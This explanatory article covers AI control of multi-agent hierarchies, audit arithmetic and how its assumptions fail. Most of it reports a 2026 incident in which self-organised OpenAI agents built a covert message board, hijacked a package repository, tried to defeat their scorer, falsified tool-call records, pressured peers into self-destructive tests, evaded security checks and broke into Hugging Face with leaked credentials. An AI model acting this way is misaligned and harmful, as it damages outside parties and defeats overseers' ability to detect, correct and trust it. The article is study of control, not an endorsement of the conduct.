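# Controlling hierarchies of AI agents that create and direct other agents

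## What is a hierarchy of AI agents, and what does it mean to control one?

A hierarchy of AI agents is a group of AI programs in which some create others, give them work and combine the results. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the situation, calls a tool (a web search, a command, an edit to a file), reads the result and calls the next tool, acting over many steps with little human input. The familiar case is one agent working for one person, but by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had tens of thousands of agents working inside the company at any moment, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, had put about 10,000 on a single math problem.

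AI control is the branch of safety research that studies how to get useful work out of an AI system without first determining whether it is trustworthy. In the simplest description, one agent does a series of separate tasks and an overseer checks a sample of them. A hierarchy fits this description poorly in several ways, and explaining them requires defining some terms.

### One coding task, from request to merge

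Suppose a shop asks an AI coding service to add a second login step to its website, a code sent by text message. The agent that receives the request reads the website's existing code, writes a plan and splits the job into the server code that sends and checks the login codes, the page where customers type them, and the tests. It creates an agent for each part and writes each one a brief. An agent that delegates like this and does little of the programming itself is an orchestrator. The three agents it creates are subagents, which work on instructions from another agent. The subagent writing the tests finds a failure it cannot explain and creates its own subagent to trace the fault. The orchestrator and all the agents created below it, directly or through others, make up an agent tree. This one has five agents on three levels.

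All five agents in the login job may run on the same trained model. The policy is the trained model that decides what an agent does, and an instance is one running copy of it, with its own task and context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: a reasoning policy (typically a language model), the tool calls available to the agent, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. At each step the agent picks a tool call, the environment returns a result, and both are added to the history. Two instances of the same policy can behave differently because their histories differ. An instance's transcript is the record of its reasoning, tool calls and outputs, so the login job leaves five transcripts.

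The subagents all edit the same copy of the shop's code, and the server-side subagent leaves a file of notes for the others. The code and notes are shared state, meaning any files, memory, caches or message channels that more than one agent can read or write. When the subagents finish, each sends a short report upward. The orchestrator combines the changes, runs the tests again and submits everything as one proposed change with a summary. An engineer at the shop reads the summary, looks through the changed lines and merges them. The engineer has read perhaps two pages, while the five full transcripts could run to hundreds.

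### Three ways to arrange many agents

In a tree of agents created by one orchestrator, instructions travel down and reports travel up. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, a January 2026 guide for developers, recommends this pattern to teams new to the field because it is simple to coordinate. A tree of n agents has n − 1 links, and if the subagents have no other channel, an overseer who reads the traffic on those links sees every message between agents.

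When agents share state, such as a file or message board they can all write to, any agent may influence any other, including those it neither directs nor reports to. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the five agents in the login job have ten pairs instead of the four links in their hierarchy.

A population is a large number of instances running in parallel, whether or not one agent created them. If a thousand customers each start a coding agent on the same afternoon, those agents form a population but not a tree. The instances may never communicate, but they may still run on the same policy.

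Real systems mix these. Kim and colleagues sort teams into four types: independent (agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs), centralised (an orchestrator talks to each agent), decentralised (every agent talks to every other) and hybrid (an orchestrator plus some talk between peers). In that study, developers chose the type in advance, but this is no longer always the case. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another, and the resulting agents divide up the work to suit the task. Hundreds of them did so unprompted in July 2026, in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An overseer may not be able to tell from such a system's design document how its agents have organised themselves.

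### Why developers split work among agents

The plainest reason to use several agents is that a language model has a finite context, and its answers can get worse as that context fills with material irrelevant to the current step. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a support agent that needs a customer's order history while it diagnoses a technical fault. Looking up the order adds over 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to the agent's context. A subagent can do the lookup in its own context and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. According to the guide, several agents also consistently do better than one when work divides into parts that can run in parallel, or when a job needs so many tools, often more than 20, that a single agent starts to pick the wrong ones.

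Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how this works in a product. When a user asks a question, a lead agent saves a plan to memory and creates usually three to five subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and a boundary to its task. The lead agent reads their findings, decides whether to create more subagents, and passes the finished report to another agent that adds citations. On Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

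Anthropic reported that agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams of agents about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as an agent working alone. The later guide says three to ten times as many. Early versions also delegated badly. Lead agents created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the brief was as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others duplicated each other's work.

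Some of the 90.2% gain surely comes from using more tokens rather than from coordination, as Anthropic acknowledges. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself. To measure what coordination adds, researchers have to give the single agent the same number of tokens as the multi-agent system.

### When a team beats one agent

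Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and varied only the model and the arrangement of agents. They tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, which gave 180 configurations. Two more benchmarks with eight models brought the total to 260. The final version of the study is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The table lists average scores from their preprint, with the change relative to the single agent.

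| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst work) | 0.349 | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 0.344 | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
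| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 0.522 | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.568 | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

Overall, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the effect varied enormously. Much of this variation can be explained from the transcripts. A financial question splits naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which three agents can read about at once. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and finishes in three turns. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which every agent could already see) to another and the crafting to a third, and used its budget on messages about these subtasks.

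The best predictor was how well the single agent did alone. Once it solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. This cut-off gave the right answer in 94% of the validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues describe it as a practical selection rule and don't claim it is universal. Workbench is an exception, since the single agent scores well above the cut-off and the decentralised team still does slightly better. The full statistical model explains a bit over a third of the variation. The teams had at most four agents, and the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. How well the cut-off applies to models since trained for teamwork is unknown.

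Kim and Liu (2026) present the choice of arrangement as a safety feature in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the earlier 180 configurations. They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because the orchestrator catches mistakes before they spread. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by tasks failed, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent. In the preprint, the factor had no significant effect on performance once other measures of coordination were included, though the journal version does find an effect when the factor is scaled by the single agent's score. The errors were also unintentional. An orchestrator that catches such errors is useful, but it is itself an agent, and these experiments did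 not test what happens when the orchestrator or a worker tries to deceive the other.

A second line of criticism concerns teams that debate an answer. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine published studies to see whether the team still wins when the single model can answer several times and take a vote. The team had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared against the vote. In one set of results, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote on the same five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. *PACE* also contains a short proof of why this can happen. If all agents receive the same material, their messages cannot add any information about the answer beyond what that material contains. Debate is then just one way to use more computation.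 A team can gain by pooling evidence only if its agents hold different pieces of it.

Teams of agents have the most to offer on jobs where no single agent sees everything. This also matters for oversight, because a reviewer who reads only one agent's transcript will miss part of what happened.

### How many agents run at once

Some deployments are now far larger than teams of four. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month, or over 21,000. A second system checks transcripts afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for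 more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Anthropic's agents therefore make more than four million decisions for each case that reaches a person. These figures are the company's own. They are consistent with an earlier report that year, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that human review of code had become the bottleneck inside the company.

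Those 30,000 agents work on many jobs, but OpenAI has put a comparable number on a single one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an attempt on a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The company divided its agents into groups, let the agents within a group message each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. It periodically used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that produced the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages, or more than eight a second, and about 130 billion tokens of output, which would take a person about three thousand years to read full-time. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a language in which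 a computer tests each step, but nobody independent had yet verified it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The amount of activity to oversee is the same whether or not the proof is correct.

It is much less clear that 10,000 agents were needed. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's public discussion of the subject, said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well and that he would not give teamwork even 10% of the credit. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also cast doubt on the need for very large teams. The largest gain came between one agent and ten. A hundred agents were far ahead of ten or thirty after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up given more time. A September paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley provides some evidence in the other direction, reporting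 one task that only a team could finish, however long a single agent had.

Economists describe the diminishing returns from adding workers with an exponent λ. In the usual form of the model, n workers progress n^λ times as fast as one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hundred agents would then progress 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent. If each is as busy as a single agent would be, they also take a hundred times as many actions, and the overseer has to answer for all of them. Adding agents therefore increases the work to check faster than it increases progress.

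### The baseline model of control

In this research, controlling an agent means assuming that it may be hostile and limiting the harm it could do if it were. The overseer restricts what the agent can access, monitors what it does, and keeps the ability to stop it. An agent is called untrusted if the overseer has to take these precautions, even though it may be well behaved.

A monitor is an automated check, usually another model, that scores how suspicious actions or transcripts are. An audit is a closer and much more expensive review of a selected few by people or strong models. The review budget is the number of audits the overseer can carry out in a given period.

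The baseline model needs only these parts. One untrusted policy does N separate tasks. The overseer audits a fraction f of them, picked at random so that the agent cannot tell which. An audit of a harmful act identifies it as harmful with probability d, the recognition rate. If the agent commits one harmful act, the chance of catching it is

f × d.

With a budget of B audits, f is B/N, so the chance of catching a single attempt is Bd/N, which halves if the work doubles and the budget stays the same. If the agent makes k independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − fd)^k. When fd is 1%, the agent has to try 69 times before the overseer has an even chance of catching it at least once. Random sampling therefore protects fairly well against harms that require many repeated acts, but very poorly against harms that require only one. Monitors are used largely to improve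 on this by directing audits toward suspicious acts instead of random ones.

### An illustrative company of 111 agents

As a made-up example of the formula, suppose one orchestrator directs 10 team leads, each of which directs 10 workers. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents, all on one policy. Together they take 10,000 actions a day, and the overseer can audit 200 of them, so f is 2%. Those audits would take ten reviewers, each checking 20 actions a day. Even 2% is high compared with the share of Anthropic's agent decisions that people see.

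If an audit detects half of the harmful actions it examines (d = 0.5), a single harmful action has a 1% chance of being discovered. An agent that took one such action every day would be discovered after 100 days on average. The typical agent takes about 90 actions a day, of which fewer than two are audited, and about one agent in six is not audited on a given day. There are 110 channels to watch if the agents communicate only along the links of the tree, but 6,105 pairs of agents might influence each other if they share a message board.

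### Five assumptions behind the formula

The 1% figure is right only if the work fits the assumptions behind f × d: there is a single actor, its tasks are separate, the overseer can attribute actions, harm is visible in a single transcript, and reviewers' errors are independent of the agent's. These assumptions are reasonable for one agent doing small, unrelated tasks, but each needs to be re-examined for the 111 agents.

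When there is only one actor, catching a harmful act also identifies the source of the problem, but in a hierarchy it may not. Suppose an audit catches one of the hundred workers causing harm. The formula does not distinguish between two possible causes. If the worker went wrong because of something it read on a web page, shutting it down may be enough. If the fault lies in the policy, the other 110 agents have it too, and it makes little sense to describe the case as one bad worker.

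Tasks are separate when what happens in one does not affect the next. In a tree of agents, a few actions near the top affect many of the actions below. If a team lead writes a bad brief in the morning, the brief shapes everything the lead's 10 workers do until evening, around 900 actions. An overseer who audits 18 of those actions is in effect seeing the results of one decision 18 times, and may find only that the workers followed the brief. The brief itself is one action among 10,000, with the same 2% chance of an audit as the correction of a typo.

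Attribution requires more than a record of which instance took each action. In the login job, suppose the server-side subagent introduces a security flaw because it followed an instruction in the shared notes file to skip a check, and a different subagent wrote those notes after reading a summary by a third. The overseer can correctly identify from the log which agent wrote the flawed line, but still not know which agent to stop.

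Another assumption is that a reviewer who reads the right transcript can see the harm, which fails when the harm is split into pieces that each look innocent. If recognising it takes two transcripts and the overseer independently samples each with a 2% chance, the chance of sampling both is 0.04%, and the reviewer would still have to connect them. The harm can be split this way without the agents planning it, because a legitimate division of labour also scatters the evidence.

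The last assumption is that the agent's choice of harmful action is unrelated to the reviewer's weak points. The recognition rate d is an average over many kinds of harmful action, so a d of 0.5 could mean 90% for half of them and 10% for the other half. If the assumption holds, the average is the right number to use. But strong models carry out many of the audits, and a reviewer that runs on the same policy as the agent, or a closely related one, will tend to miss the same flaws that the agent overlooks in its own work. A hostile agent could pick those flaws on purpose. In the illustrative company, d falls to 0.1 for those actions, and the chance of catching one drops from one in 100 to one in 500, even though the overseer still does 200 audits a day.

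## What happened when about 1,200 agents organised themselves?

Someone designed the illustrative company's hierarchy of 111 agents, but a much larger one formed at OpenAI in July 2026 without a designer. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Some began directing others, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The group came to resemble a tree, or several overlapping trees, although no orchestrator had created it.

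Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI control. The other account, a technical report by OpenAI, covers the intrusions, the company's response and the training of the models involved. The two accounts agree on what happened but differ on a few points of interpretation.

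### The test and its shared repository

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

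Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, with no direct access to the internet. But they could all install software from the same internal package repository, where each agent could leave traces of its activity and see those left by others. OpenAI had provided this shared state for another purpose.

### Two months of warnings

The first known sign was a file that an agent wrote to the repository on April 20. During a training run on May 12, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and started writing their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the repository, so none of this required a break-in. By May 26, agents had also used the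 repository to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the repository. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the run and saw that the agents were using the repository as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents continued for another week, until the repository failed late on July 4. During the recovery, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the repository down, built a new one, closed the route to administrator access and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

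OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand its significance. The repairs dealt with a compromised piece of software and erased the old messages. But the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could reach both the message board and the internet, and its agents went looking for both again. Some agents in the new run were exchanging messages less than a day after the first ones started.

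### From one request for help to 1,200 participants

At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 posted a message in the rebuilt repository asking for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to exploit could not expose the hidden data. Other agents had been using a different message board for several hours, but the one in the repository grew much faster. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

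Most of the messages passed on knowledge or asked for it. The investigators sorted them by their opening words and found about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and 7,000 results. Only about 3,800 were explicit coordination, such as a plan, a claim to a piece of work or a veto. The last figure is probably too low, because agents also gave orders inside ordinary replies.

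Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task in the test. They hesitated to rely on this method because they had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer, probably another model, would read each transcript and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their calculated answer described themselves as "poisoned". Much of the organisation that followed was an attempt to get around the check they expected. In fact OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated answer.

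### A handover, and work passed down the line

About ten hours after the message board opened, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, which is the amount of computation an agent may use before its run ends. The founder reasoned that this agent could take over the research, so it posted its notes as an encoded file. The new agent read the notes, skipped a line of work the founder had already covered, and started giving out assignments, so the project could continue after the founder's run ended.

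The successor wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything. It then sent hundreds of assignments, most of them to replace the programs under attack with easier ones, alter the records of what agents had done, or interfere with the grading. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. The share was closer to 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become busier. These percentages are rough because the investigators had to combine two ways of counting assignments.

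Agents that accepted an assignment often subdelegated, passing parts of it on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work from the successor, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, or between 180 and 600 of the 1,200 participants. Even 180 is a large number for the successor to have reached, since it had created none of the agents it directed.

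In one of these projects, agents tried to find out how the scorer worked. But the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, when that agent was about to shut down. Agent 49903 proposed an experiment that would send information back to the message board after submission. Several agents near the end of their runs tried it on July 9, but interest then faded. The successor read the early reports, decided the work was a priority, and assigned three agents in turn to continue it and recruit volunteers. Many attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, a recruiter found a promising volunteer, about half a dozen other agents gave it technical help, and its experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The result was small for so much work, but no single agent could have obtained it, because the agent that ran the experiment would never see the outcome.

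The agents also developed rules for working together. They used words such as "hold", "veto", "owner" and "stop" to protect shared files and equipment. One team had agreed that only one agent could write to a certain file. When the file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well elsewhere. One agent proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. Agents sometimes ignored holds, and some clashed over changes to shared work. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had sent an instruction, and they sent 429 signed messages that day.

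Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* is partly right to call the group a "sprawling hierarchy" and the successor its new boss. Orders passed down through several levels, but even while the successor was active, other agents gave nine in ten of the assignments, and many participants chose their own work. The group was closer to a crowd with several chains of command. Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much the coordination helped. The agents never found a general way past the scorer in the period the investigators studied, and some of the activity may have distracted them from looking for one.

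### Recruiters and volunteers

Some experiments, which Wijk and colleagues call self-risking, could crash an agent's container or destroy the program it needed for its own task. Much of the group's progress depended on these experiments. To get them run, the successor appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk.

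An early incident on July 9 shows how severe the risk was. Several agents were trying to find out whether they could force a container to reset, and one volunteered to test it. It announced the test and promised to report back, but its transcript ends right after the experiment. Ten minutes later, the others had received no report and were warning everyone not to repeat the attempt.

Recruiters sometimes pushed reluctant agents to take part. One agent promised to give up its run for a test, then tried to delay by two hours. Another told it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already "poisoned" and had nothing to lose, and that the result would "save hundreds" of others. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. A different agent hesitated because it still had a very large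 budget, but gave in after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects were close to zero anyway.

These agents had no instruction to help one another, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. However, volunteers often gave up little by their own estimate, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would reject them whatever they did. The case of the agent with a large budget is better evidence that peer pressure could change a decision. In either case, an overseer who expected each agent to protect its own score would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

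### The attack on Hugging Face

The founder began the search for a way into Hugging Face. On July 9 it found a dataset there with records from a similar test, which it thought might contain useful information. Access required the owner's approval, so the founder asked on the message board whether anyone had login credentials. On July 10 another agent found working credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it posted them for everyone.

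At about 04:40 on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. After a second agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Around 16:00, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it soon became one of the main coordinators of the attack. The successor was not one of them. It gave out some related assignments, but the agents it sent to look for a link between Hugging Face and the test found none, and it appears to have lost interest.

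When the attack started, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack, although some took part only briefly. The share of agents involved rose from about 20% to over 90% during July 11, and by that afternoon roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack. In total, about 700 agents participated.

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. They went from running code in one place to controlling machines across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

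At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. The cause is unknown, but Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. It is unclear whether losing the coordinators caused the fall, because many ordinary participants disappeared at the same time and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

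When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19 an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the repository, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that evening. They linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced the connection on July 21. The detection came eight days after the attack began and six days after Hugging Face had ended it. Responders disabled 311 sections of the repository that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

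Stopping the original agents did not remove what they had stored. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted its system of signatures. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found materials in the repository from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

The agents' tasks had a lot to do with what happened. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, in many attempts. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An unsolved task may just be very hard, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. This was unintentional, as it is often difficult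 to tell whether a flaw in a program can be exploited.

An agent with an impossible task had no legitimate options left, and this model was unusually persistent. The agent searched its environment for other tools, and the repository was one of the few things it could reach. When it found the message board, it also found other agents with the same problem.

Longer runs also made agents more likely to participate on the message board. OpenAI gave agents different allowances for reasoning, some far beyond what its products offer, and participation rose with the allowance. The effect of longer runs is hard to separate from the effect of impossible tasks, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that cannot solve it keeps going and has more time to find the message board. OpenAI did not report an experiment that varied one while holding the other fixed, so the figure of 47 may partly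 reflect longer runs.

Training also contributed. OpenAI's review found that agents had in rare cases learned to improvise channels for working together, even in tasks where OpenAI had given them no tool for it.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

The best evidence of the agents' motives is the reasoning that each one wrote as it worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between 8 and 9 a.m. on July 11, the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

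| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever might turn up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

The analysis allowed one main reason per agent, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI puts more emphasis on stealing answers, and describes agents that looked for solutions online instead of doing the task. The scorer explanation fits the rest of the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. An impossible task has no genuine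 solution to steal, but past attempts could still show how the scorer judged them.

Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. So most of the recruits in that hour joined because the attack looked useful and others were already taking part. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that hacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

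Other agents made similar admissions. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Such restraint was rare, and the investigators found no agent that alerted a person.

Neither account found evidence that the agents had a long-term hostile aim, such as gaining lasting power over OpenAI or harming people for its own sake. The agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step. They seldom reasoned about hiding from people, and the clearest examples were misleading descriptions on files they sent to Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that a separate search for severe deception had so far found nothing notable.

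The searches could have missed a few serious cases among more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigators could not run the research model to see how it behaved in other situations, and their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. A narrow aim is a reasonable explanation for what the agents did, but the records cannot rule out that some of them had other aims.

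Some agents had also falsified parts of those records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false tool-call records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they identified were small tests, and the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither explains the difference.

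The lack of an overall hostile plan is only partly reassuring. Hugging Face still suffered a serious intrusion because hundreds of agents were trying to get a better score on a test. An overseer who looked only for plots against the developer would have found nothing wrong with most of these agents.

### How independent was the investigation?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. This scope left out the earlier incidents in training and the events of July 19. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had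 worked.

The investigators' access to the evidence improved greatly between visits. At first they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon about 285. A later check by OpenAI suggested that these contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93. They conclude that they had a bit over 90% of the message board activity for that week, which makes the main numbers much more credible than numbers from the first selection would have been. The main numbers still depend heavily on AI agents that read the transcripts and made mistakes.

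OpenAI could remove any information that was not public, and it limited the published version to 30 passages of raw reasoning. It also gave feedback on emphasis and tone. The investigators write that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. They had not seen OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not verify it. Because OpenAI supplied the data for both accounts, the two confirm each other less than separate investigations would.

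### OpenAI's view that this was an outlier

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also notes that the agents lacked the protections in its products. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in those products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An automated reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case tested.

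Several elements of the attack were not unusual, though its scale was. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, during training tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it is difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Researchers at the company told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had a general tendency to create unauthorised message boards. The investigators note that similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

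A hundredfold reduction in each agent's tendency may also protect less well than it appears to, because a group needs only one founder. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board that others will join. About 20 would do so, and at least one almost certainly would. If each agent's chance falls to 1 in 100,000, the expected number of founders drops to 0.2, but the chance of at least one is still 18%. OpenAI's experiments measured how often agents compromise infrastructure, not how often they start message boards, and did not test how the protections perform once thousands of agents can talk to each other.

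## How many adversaries are there when agents share a model?

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nearly all of them ran on two models, and one message board linked them into a single group, so an overseer could count the adversaries by run, by model or as one group. That choice affects whether the overseer responds by stopping 700 runs, withdrawing a model or closing the board.

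Threat accounting means listing who could cause harm, what access they have, and how likely they are to act together. With many agents, the hardest part is estimating that likelihood, because ten agents that fail for the same reason on the same day may cause one large problem rather than ten small ones.

### Policies, instances, trees and groups

The illustrative company's 111 agents all run on one policy, so an overseer who counts policies finds one possible adversary. This count is right for a flaw that comes from training, because every copy has it. But it leaves out problems that arise after an agent starts work, such as a worker following an instruction that someone planted on a web page. It also leaves out differences in access, since the same policy may be able to read files in a hundred places and release software in only one.

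Counting each instance as an adversary gives 111. Each instance has its own transcript and permissions, and an overseer can stop any one of them in seconds. This count is weak because it treats the instances as separate. If the fault lies in the policy they share, a fresh copy that replaces a bad worker will have the same fault.

The company has only one agent tree, and counting by tree is useful for adding up what its agents can access. Suppose one worker can read the customer database but cannot reach the internet, while another can reach the internet but cannot read the database. Neither can leak customer records alone, but together they can. However, counting trees misses links between them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes such links in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories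 to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that those agents had created.

The remaining option is to count groups linked by shared state. The company has ten such groups plus the orchestrator if each team lead and its ten workers keep notes that nobody else can read, but only one group if all the agents can write to one message board. This count would have identified the group in July if OpenAI had thought of its package repository as a message channel. But it misses agents that fail in the same way without communicating, such as copies of one policy that work for separate customers.

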